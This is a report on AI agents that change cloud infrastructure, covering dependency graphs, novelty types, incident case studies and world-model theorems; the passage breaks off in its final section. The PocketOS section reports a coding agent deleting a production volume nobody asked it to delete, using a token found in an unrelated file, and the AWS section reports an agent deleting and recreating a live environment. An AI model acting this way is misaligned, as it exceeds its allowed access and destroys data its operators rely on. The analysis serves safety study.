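# Predicting the effects of untried actions by AI agents in infrastructure operations

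## Infrastructure agents, dependencies and novel actions

An infrastructure agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that can itself change computing, network or physical infrastructure. It can restart a service, change a configuration, reroute traffic or delete a resource. The agent works out its own commands from the alerts and measurements it receives, unlike the scripts operators have long used for such work, which repeat steps a person wrote beforehand.

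Microsoft already sells one such agent, Azure SRE Agent, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells another, AWS DevOps Agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, lists four systems with reports of production use. One of them, XiHe, helped with more than 3,000 incidents in twelve months and cut the time to find a root cause by 25.8%.

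That is a gain in diagnosis, but changing the system is riskier because other components rely on the one the agent changes. A downstream effect is a change in how one of those other components works, such as a payment page timing out when a database is restarted. An engineer who has run the system for years may remember this effect, but an agent facing the restart for the first time has no such memory. Whether a learned system can forecast the effect anyway is an open question.

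### From alert to command

Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* describes the agent's working loop as detect, investigate, explain, propose, approve, execute and verify. The benchmark *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows this loop in more detail. It puts agents in charge of live demonstration applications (two web shops and a train-ticket site) and injects about sixty faults into each run.

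The work starts with alerts, automatic notices that a measurement has crossed a limit. The agent then reads telemetry (the measurements, logs and request traces that the services emit) to look for the faulty service and the code or configuration responsible. After diagnosing the fault, it picks a command. The benchmark offers restarts, scaling, rollback to an earlier version, configuration changes, feature flags (switches that turn a function on or off) and patches to the source code. After executing the command, the agent checks whether the symptom has gone.

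In one run, a shop's checkout service received a faulty version label while four other faults were active. An agent that uses fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to diagnose faults identified the service and the label, and rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began. The service was healthy again within another five minutes.

Successes like this were rare. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and in the main comparison none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The test was hard because each fault lasted four to twelve minutes, about six were active at a time, and the agent got one turn every two minutes. Tian and colleagues kept each run under $8 and used two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so stronger models could score higher. They note that agents fixed up to 78.5% of the problems on an earlier benchmark with one fault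 at a time.

An agent needs permissions to do any of this. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes an agent with its own identity, to which the customer grants rights over chosen groups of resources. At the Reader level, the agent can look at resources and query logs, but it must temporarily use an administrator's rights for each change. At the Privileged level, it can carry out approved changes directly. Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains a separate setting that determines whether a person must approve the agent's actions. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and a person accepts or refuses it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards.

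On 25 August 2026, AWS gave its agent the power to make changes. The ready-made policy for this, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (AWS, 2026), allows nearly every action on every resource. The main exceptions are services that manage accounts and identities. The policy sets only an upper limit on what the agent can do. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) reports that a person must approve each change. The agent then receives temporary credentials for that one operation, provided it is on a list that AWS maintains. In Takayama's trial, the agent diagnosed a missing network route and added it after a click on "Approve", and the application recovered. An attempt to fix a firewall rule failed because the operation was not on the list.

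### Why the agent's own checks cover only part of the system

An agent that verifies its work can still miss damage, and one reason is that it may lack permission to inspect the affected resources. AWS warns that its map of a customer's system can show resources whose details the agent is not allowed to retrieve. The agent then knows that a resource exists but cannot check its condition.

Access to the evidence is not enough, since an agent also has to look in the right place. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents on simulated incidents at IBM. Often the decisive evidence existed but the agent never fetched it. The agent had the evidence and ignored it in only a few cases. The study was about diagnosis, but a check after a repair has the same weakness because it covers only the components the agent thought to check.

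The tests are local too. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edits one repository (the store of code for one project) and runs that repository's tests. Every test can pass while a consumer, a component that depends on the changed interface, fails elsewhere. The paper calls this a silent break. Some silent breaks appear only later. If a change breaks a job that runs on the last day of the month, a check on the tenth won't detect the failure.

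### Dependencies and affected sets

Operators record how components depend on each other in a dependency graph. The nodes are components such as services, databases and configurations, and an arrow runs from each component to every component it relies on. Effects travel against the arrows, from the component that changed to those that rely on it.

A hidden dependency is a real dependency that is missing from the graph in use. Jha and colleagues describe a typical case in which a gateway calls a processing service only for certain kinds of request, and nobody registered the link. Other hidden dependencies run through physical equipment, which a graph of software calls does not show. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) mentions a workload migration that overloads a cooling circuit, after which the machines in a whole rack slow down to reduce heat. A graph can also have the opposite error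 and show a dependency that ended years ago. It therefore helps to mark some links as verified dependencies, meaning that someone confirmed their existence and effect by a stated test on a stated date.

The affected set of an action is the set of components whose working state the action changes. Su and colleagues call it the blast set and define it as

B(s, a) = { v : the state of v after action a differs from its state before },

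where s is the state of the whole system and v runs over its components, each of which is either working or broken. The set depends on s as well as on a, so the same command can be harmless on Monday and break five services on Friday.

Blast radius is the size of the affected set, often weighted by traffic or importance. In practice, the term usually refers to an estimate made before the action. The network agent in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) computes this estimate before each repair. It considers which services and customers would suffer if the action went wrong, whether spare equipment can absorb the loss, and whether other work in progress could make it worse. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action and calls a person. The estimate can be no more accurate than the dependency map it relies on, and the true affected set is known only when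 the action is carried out.

### A worked example: renaming a column

Suppose two services, "orders" and "invoices", read the same database. A third, "web", relies on "orders". A fourth, "reports", also reads the database, but nobody recorded this dependency. An agent renames a column in the database and updates "orders" to use the new name.

The simplest forecast from a dependency graph lists every component with a path of arrows to the thing that changed. Su and colleagues call this method reachability. Here it lists "orders", "invoices" and "web".

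| Component | Does the graph show a path to the database? | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| orders | yes | at risk | works, because the agent updated it |
| invoices | yes | at risk | breaks |
| web | yes, through orders | at risk | works, because orders works |
| reports | no | safe | breaks |

Precision is the share of the forecast that turns out right. The forecast named three components and one of them broke, so precision is 1/3. Recall is the share of the real breakages that the forecast caught. Two components broke and the forecast named one, so recall is 1/2. F1 combines the two measures in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

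F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4.

It is easy to score well on either precision or recall alone. A forecast that every component will break has perfect recall. In this example, where two of four components broke, it would also have an F1 of 0.67. If two of forty had broken, its precision would be 2/40 and its F1 about 0.1. A score therefore means little without the size of the system and the share of components that broke.

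F1 also counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which operators rarely do. The false alarm about "web" wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The miss on "reports" might put a wrong figure in the accounts, or have no effect if nobody reads the reports any more. Weights can account for such differences. The blast radius of the rename is two by a plain count, but when weighted by traffic it might come almost entirely from "invoices".

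The two kinds of error have different causes. "Orders" and "web" are false alarms because a path in the graph shows that a change could reach a component, but not whether the component tolerates it. More detail about each consumer would help. "Reports" is a miss because the arrow is missing from the graph, and reading the graph more carefully would not reveal it. Su and colleagues built both problems into their simulated systems. Their graph extraction program loses 60% of one service's reads of another's database columns, and 34.8% of the broken consumers in their test cases were reachable only through lost links. They chose the loss rates to imitate real extraction failures, so these figures describe their simulator and were not measured in any company's systems.

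### Type, state and combination novelty

A consequence predictor is a learned model that takes a state and a proposed action and forecasts the resulting effects. It might learn from past executions what the dependency graph lacks. Its accuracy on an action absent from those executions depends heavily on how the action differs from them.

An action has type novelty when the training data contain no actions of its type. For example, an agent might propose a column rename when the training data contain thousands of restarts and configuration changes but no column renames.

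State novelty occurs when an agent takes a known action in a new system or state. Suppose the data contain many renames, but all from systems where the graph listed every reader. Renaming the column in the example database is then a familiar command in a new situation, because "reports" reads the column and the graph does not list it as a reader.

Combination novelty means known actions in a new combination or at a new scale. For example, an operator may have restarted each of three copies of a database many times, always while the other two carried the traffic. Restarting all three together requires no new command, but it takes the database down. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* addresses this danger by checking for spare equipment and other work in progress, using calculation without learning.

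A novelty measure that counts similar past actions can miss what makes an action dangerous. Su and colleagues choose which changes to execute for training data partly by a novelty score of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier executions with the same kind of action, the same kind of target and a similar number of recorded incoming links. An action without precedent scores 1, and one with four precedents scores 0.2. The rename in the example would get a low novelty score after a few renames of other columns with two recorded readers, because the score ignores the unrecorded reader that makes the rename dangerous. Su and colleagues also assume that deployed systems and changes resemble the training data, and they make no claim beyond that. Their simulated test systems are absent from the training data but belong to the same family as the training systems, so they test only fairly mild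 state novelty and do not test type novelty.

### What an action may touch, what it breaks and what can be undone

People often confuse three questions about an agent's action: whether the agent is allowed to change a resource, what will break if it does, and whether anyone can undo the damage. All three arose when an agent deleted production data at the software company PocketOS. A safeguard can address one of these questions without addressing the others.

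An operator can check a policy to see what an agent is allowed to change, but not what a change will break. In the column example, the agent may be allowed to alter the database, and the rename, with its matching update to "orders", looks complete to a person approving the command. In the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, no method attempted a forbidden operation. Yet with ReAct, a common agent design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, 22% of actions with one model and 35% with the other fell outside the part of the system that the incident affected. These actions were all permitted, but the percentages don't show how many did harm.

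An action is irreversible if no available sequence of actions can restore the earlier state. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a security agent, classifies countermeasures as reversible, such as ending a user's session, or irreversible, such as wiping data. The agent needs a person's authorization for anything irreversible. According to Takayama, AWS's agent refuses to delete resources such as storage buckets and tables even if the policy permits it and the operator approves.

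A ban on deletions would not block the rename, because the rename deletes nothing. Restoring only the old column name would break "orders", which now uses the new one, so the agent has to revert the column and "orders" together. Even that repairs only the digital state. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) separates digital rollback from physical compensation because restoring a database snapshot cannot erase a shipment or a human decision. For example, if a manager has already ordered stock based on a broken report, reverting the rename does not cancel the order.

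## Incident reports: actions whose effects were not foreseen

Public accounts describe two cases in which an AI agent deleted part of a live system, one at PocketOS in April 2026 and one at AWS in December 2025. Amazon denies that AI caused the AWS deletion. Two larger outages in late 2025, at AWS and at the network company Cloudflare, involved no AI agent, and both operators published detailed post-mortems.

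### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production data to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about thirty hours later.

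The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string that works like a password for commands sent by software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway's services. The API required no confirmation, and the command deleted the volume in nine seconds.

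The volume held both PocketOS's live production database and its backups. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Companies that had joined PocketOS in the past three months no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

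The only evidence of what the agent assumed is its answer when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether staging and production shared the volume and without reading Railway's documentation.

Crane calls this text a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain an action writes a new text to fit the conversation, and this text need not match the process that led to the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advised readers to treat the self-reported details cautiously. Railway confirms the command, but the agent may have made a wrong forecast about the deletion or no forecast at all. A better predictor would correct a wrong forecast. If the agent made none, something would also have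 to make it consult the predictor.

Crane also concludes that the agent broke its safety rules. One of the rules the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but a call to Railway's API is not a git command. The other forbids guessing, which is hard for software to enforce. Crane argues that written instructions cannot be the only safeguard and that the API and its tokens should enforce the limits.

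### Railway's account and the recovery

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the command but not about the tokens or the backups.

Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token. Abdelwahab replied that customers can choose a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He admitted that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both men are partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab described none that limits its holder to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion of a production volume, but PocketOS may have needed a production token for its domains, and that token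 might still have allowed the deletion.

Crane believed that deleting the volume had also deleted the backups, and he cited Railway's documentation. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's customer dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, though he does not specify which copy his colleagues restored. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data came back on 27 April, "apparently in full". The harm was therefore about three days without recent records, plus the work of reconstructing them, rather than the permanent loss Crane feared.

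Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reported almost the same accident on Railway's forum, though the post mentions no AI agent. Another customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place, and the customer deleted the wrong one with the same API command. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, as its documentation warns, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Railway's chief executive still first told Crane that a deletion like the one at PocketOS "shouldn't be possible". After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the recovery period to deletions made through the API.

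The effect of the command was therefore already documented. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains why an agent working in staging targeted a production volume. The agent missed a dependency if the two environments shared the volume, or confused one volume with another if they did not. In both cases, the deletion is best classed as state novelty, because deleting a volume is a common command but this volume held live data and its backups. This label is a judgment, because nobody outside Anthropic can check what the model saw in training.

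### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had interrupted a customer-facing AWS system two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and that Kiro decided it was best to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the change did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

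The newspaper reported a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects this account. It describes the December event as a brief and extremely limited interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default. It said that AI tools were involved by coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Amazon first said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called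 the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon and the newspaper disagree more about the cause than about the events. Both describe an interruption in December and overly broad permissions, and both report that AWS afterwards required a second person to review access to production. Amazon's post does not mention the 13 hours or the decision to delete and recreate, so those details rest only on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

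Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but permissions only make an action possible. If Kiro chose to delete a live environment, that choice was also a cause. Amazon's claim about how often mistakes happen is harder to assess because the company gave no figures.

This case is much harder to reconstruct than PocketOS. Neither side has described the task, what Kiro assumed or which dependency it overlooked. Developers often delete and rebuild test environments, which does no harm because nobody is using them. In a live service, customers have to wait until the rebuild finishes. If the newspaper's account is right, this was probably state novelty too, with a routine action applied to a system in use.

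In a later incident at Amazon, a person acted on an agent's advice. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports on outages of the company's retail website in March 2026 and traces "inaccurate advice" from an AI agent to an old wiki. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code was not the cause. An agent with permission to make changes could act on the same outdated page without an engineer in between.

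### Two outages without an AI agent

On 19 October 2025, ordinary automation cut off DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services rely on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the programs that maintain DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. The fault developed in four steps:

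1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual cleanup and deleted the old plan, which was now in use. DynamoDB's main address then led nowhere.

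The automation could not repair the empty record. Engineers restored it after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted almost twelve hours longer because the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software must check in with every physical server every few minutes, and these checks rely on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed to reconnect that the attempts expired before they could finish, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for ending this self-sustaining overload. Later, new virtual machines came into service before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks treated working machines as faulty and took them out of use.

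The outage also stopped customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, from using certain login credentials in every region, because a defect made Redshift call an identity service in Northern Virginia. A dependency graph that treated the regions as separate would not have shown this dependency.

The first failure is a case of combination novelty. The Enactors routinely applied plans and cleaned up old ones, and only the timing of these actions was new.

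On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions stopped most of the traffic that Cloudflare carries for a large number of websites (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Engineers had let database users see the details of tables that they could already use indirectly. One program regularly queried the database for a list of columns to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The query did not specify a database, so after the change it also returned duplicates from a second one. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits the detector uses to recognize bots. With the duplicates, it exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200 features, and the software crashed.

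Cloudflare had introduced the permission change gradually, but it sent each new file to its whole network. The program built a file every five minutes, which was good or bad depending on which part of the database the query reached. The network kept recovering and failing again, so engineers suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers stopped the bad files almost three hours after the first errors.

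Some customers still used an older version of the traffic software, which showed no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people as a result. An agent that looked only for error messages after the change would have missed this problem.

Granting database access is a familiar action, so this is a case of state novelty. The hidden dependency was in a query that worked only while the second set of tables was invisible.

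A smaller Cloudflare failure in February 2026 shows that conventional software can also misinterpret an instruction. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a cleanup job meant to remove unused ranges of network addresses. The job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them and withdrew about 1,100 ranges before engineers intervened.

### Would prediction, permissions or backups have prevented the harm?

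The answers in this table are judgments made in hindsight, since nobody has rerun these incidents with the safeguards in place.

| Case | Novelty | Better prediction | Narrower permissions | Separate backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | State | Yes, if the agent had checked what used the volume | Yes, with a token for staging or for domains only | Would have reduced the loss, but not stopped the deletion |
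| AWS Cost Explorer | Probably state | Unknown, as the agent's information is not public | Yes, on both accounts | Probably not, as neither account mentions lost data |
| AWS DynamoDB | Combination | Only with an analysis of how the Enactors' timing could overlap | Only with a rule against deleting a plan in use | No, as the problem was a wrong record and then an overload |
| Cloudflare | State | Yes, with a trial of the query under the new permissions | No, as the engineers were entitled to make the change | No, an earlier file was available but engineers first had to find the cause |

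In the PocketOS incident, the agent could have better predicted the effects of its action without a learned model, by looking up which service used the volume and reading a warning in the documentation. In the DynamoDB incident, a learned predictor might even have wrongly classified the deletion as safe. If it had been trained on past cleanups, its training data would have contained many harmless deletions of old plans and little evidence that this one would be different.

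Narrower permissions help when the harmful action lies outside the job. Managing domains does not require permission to delete storage, so PocketOS could have given up that permission without losing anything it needed. The Enactors, however, had to replace and delete plans to do their work. At Cloudflare, the harmful change was part of an effort to control database access more precisely.

Most of the operators' remedies limit damage without predicting it. Railway delayed deletions, and AWS required a second reviewer after the Cost Explorer event. After the DynamoDB outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to cap how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several machines, can remove when health checks fail. Cloudflare decided to check the files it generates as strictly as files from outsiders. AWS also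 planned new tests of EC2's recovery process, which could reveal some failures in advance.

### What incident reports cannot show

These reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes the number of similar actions that agents completed without harm. If an agent guesses that a deletion affects only staging and happens to be right, no one writes a report. Haranas attributes the largest cloud outages of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, but his list does not include how many changes agents and other software made, so it does not show that agents are safer.

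Dramatic cases also receive far more attention. The two Railway customers lost production volumes to the same command in the same month. The case involving an AI agent and a written "confession" became international news, while the other remained a forum thread with a single reply. GeekWire noted that numerous outlets similarly picked up the Cost Explorer story as an example of the risks of AI agents.

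These accounts often come from people or companies with a stake in them. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own agent in the same post that explains the deletion, and Amazon was defending a product it sells. The post-mortems on DynamoDB and Cloudflare contain much more technical detail, but the operators wrote those too.

Incident databases can then repeat early errors. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. It is dated 27 April, the day Railway recovered the data. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, not the length of the outage. A researcher who relied on this entry would record the data loss as permanent.

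PocketOS's recovery may not be typical either. Railway told the customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier that the deletion was permanent. A later customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer then cited Abdelwahab's post and asked Railway's engineers to look into a similar recovery.

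## Theory: when past data can predict an untried action

Suppose an operator has restarted a database a thousand times, but never while a backup was running. A restart during a backup might be harmless or might ruin the backup. The records fit both possibilities equally well, and more restarts without a backup would not change that. In statistics, an effect is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The records alone do not identify the effect of a restart during a backup.

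A forecaster can still predict the effect by making an assumption, such as that backups make no difference to restarts. A learned model also relies on assumptions, but they are usually unwritten. Its training determines which past cases count as similar to the new one. The forecast may well be right, but nobody can confirm it from the records.

Even records that cover every state may not be enough, because they show only which things happened together. Suppose a cache (a store of saved answers that reduces the database's work) and a website are both slow 40% of the time and both fast 40% of the time. Only the cache is slow 10% of the time, and only the website is slow the other 10%. An agent proposes replacing the cache with one that is always fast.

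Suppose a website is slow 50% of the time overall but only 20% of the time when its cache is fast, and an agent is considering replacing the cache with one that is always fast. If a slow cache makes the website slow, the website will be slow 20% of the time after the change. If a slow website makes the cache slow instead, the new cache will make no difference, and the website will still be slow 50% of the time. Both explanations produce the same records. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the joint distribution of two quantities does not in general determine which one causes the other.

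Speeding up the cache for an hour would show which explanation is right, but that would mean trying the action. Without a trial, a cautious agent can treat both explanations as possible and plan for the worse one. Some formal proposals for limiting harm are based on this idea.

### Forecasts from separate mechanisms

A causal model makes stronger assumptions and gets more forecasts in return. It gives each component a mechanism, a rule for how likely each state of the component is, given the states of its direct causes. Multiplying these rules gives the probability of any state of the whole system:

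P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | causes of vₙ).

A forecaster can predict the effects of setting one component to a chosen state by dropping that component's rule from the product and keeping all the others. This assumes that changing one rule doesn't change the others. If that is true, the forecaster can learn each rule from different past actions and combine them to predict the effects of an action nobody has taken.

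For example, suppose a website reads from a cache and a reporting service reads from a queue. The operator has often switched off the cache, and the website failed 10% of those times. The operator has also often paused the queue, and reporting failed 5% of those times. Nobody has done both at once, so doing both is a case of combination novelty. If the website's mechanism involves only the cache and the reporting mechanism involves only the queue, the operator can still forecast that both services will keep working with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

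The forecast fails if both services fall back on the same database. Suppose the database can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. The website sends it another 300 without the cache, and reporting sends it another 300 without the queue. Either action alone raises the load to 900, which the database can handle, but both together raise it to 1,200 and overload the database.

The model left out the database's load because no past action had pushed it high enough to matter. A model that included both fallbacks and the database's capacity would have predicted the overload by adding the loads from the two fallbacks. Verified knowledge of dependencies can therefore replace past data on the combination, provided it includes how much load each dependency can bear.

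Type novelty is harder, because a causal model can forecast the effect of a column rename only if it contains a rule for how each reader reacts to a missing column, and data from thousands of restarts would not supply that rule. Richens and Everitt also mention that some changes, such as a change in the set of variables, do not naturally fit this framework. An agent that adds a new kind of component makes this kind of change.

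### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that, in their setting, a learned agent cannot cope with new conditions without a causal model. Their agent observes part of an environment, makes one decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. They then change the environment through local interventions, which fix or shift the value of one variable regardless of the others. They also allow mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random.

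The theorem's two main assumptions are that the agent's decision does not influence the environment and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. For almost all decision problems that meet these assumptions, the agent's optimal decisions under every mixture determine the causal graph and all the probabilities that the payoff depends on. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average.

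If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

The proof finds the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the cache example, suppose the agent earns a point for correctly forecasting whether the website will be slow. Someone makes the cache fast and, with probability r, also forces the website to be slow. If p is the chance that the website is slow with a fast cache, the total chance of a slow website is

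r + (1 − r)p.

An optimal agent switches its forecast from "fast" to "slow" when this total passes 1/2. If it switches at r = 0.375, then p must be 0.2, so its forecasts match the explanation in which the cache slows the website. Under the other explanation, p is 0.5 and the agent would switch as soon as r rose above zero. With enough questions like this, an observer can reconstruct the whole model from the agent's decisions.

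The theorem applies to a consequence predictor that only issues forecasts, but not to an infrastructure agent that carries out its own decisions, because those decisions change the environment.

### An error bound for agents that act

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem for agents that act in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, that the agent sees the full state, and that the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

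The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as restarting a service and then reaching a state in which it works. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a restart fails 10% of the time and an agent handles goals of up to 201 steps with δ = 0.1, the error bound is √(0.18 / 180), or about 0.032. The estimated failure rate therefore lies between 6.8% and 13.2%.

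The bound is less informative for rare outcomes. If the restart destroys data once in a thousand times, the bound on the same agent's error is 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. An agent that treated data loss as impossible would be within the bound. For the bound to fall to half the true probability, the agent would have to handle goals of almost 8,900 steps. Richens and colleagues note that such agents may not need to learn some low-probability transitions.

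The proof again relies on choices between two goals. Suppose the agent can aim for "at most k of the next ten restarts fail" or "more than k fail", and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If restarts fail 30% of the time, the chance of at most two failures is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A good agent therefore starts to prefer the first goal at k = 3, which suggests a failure rate of about 3/10. Goals that cover more restarts give a finer estimate.

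An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. An agent trained only to clear the current alert is similar, so its skill at clearing alerts is weak evidence that it can predict a repair's other effects.

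Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered world model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Agents that see only part of the system

Infrastructure agents never see the full state, as with the hidden reader in the column example. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires δ to be below 1/2 and loosens the bound, from 0.032 to 0.054 for the restart that fails 10% of the time, with goals of 201 steps and δ = 0.1.

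The extension holds even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that his goals refer to the real states, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing it. The best strategy for these goals is to choose the first action carefully and then act at random until the goal comes about. The agent needs to know the probabilities only for that first choice. He adds that the theorem might fail if goals had to be reached quickly. Time limits matter in infrastructure operations, where an operator could hardly let an agent restart services at random until it reached a goal.

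An agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying system if its goals refer only to what it observes. Operators often set such goals, for example clearing an alert or bringing a measurement back to normal. An agent could meet such a goal every time and never learn that its repairs break "reports", because no measurement shows it.

### What the theorems leave open

The table compares the conditions of the three results.

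| Result | Does the agent act on the system? | Does the system change? | Can the agent have a partial view? | Can actions be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt (2024) | No | Yes | Yes | Does not arise |
| Richens and colleagues (2025) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cifuentes (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of these theorems covers an agent acting in a system it has not encountered before, which is what state novelty often means in practice. The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Operators also change their systems with every software release, so the probabilities that the 2025 theorem treats as fixed stay the same only for a while.

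All three results also start from the assumption that the agent is competent. They show that an agent that copes with a wide range of goals or changes must have a model. They cannot be used to certify a particular agent until someone has shown that it copes, and for an untried action, that means trying the action. If an agent has handled a thousand restarts well, it has shown competence at restarts, but the theorems give no reason to trust its forecast for a deletion.

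Richens and colleagues propose extracting the world model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans. They argue that the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, so the check would work best when it matters most. The check could expose an agent's mistaken beliefs about familiar actions. But the error bound for the extracted model also depends on the agent's competence, so it offers no assurance about actions that nobody has tested the agent on.

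The theorems require every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible actions such as deleting the only copy of a database. The proof does not work for these actions because it uses goals that require the agent to return to the same state many times and repeat the action. An agent might still forecast a deletion correctly, but the theorems do not guarantee accurate forecasts for irreversible actions, where errors would do the most harm.

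### The error floor of a dependency graph

Su and colleagues derive another limit on prediction. A predictor that receives only a dependency graph and a proposed change must give the same forecast for any two systems whose graphs and changes are identical, even if a component breaks in one system and keeps working in the other.

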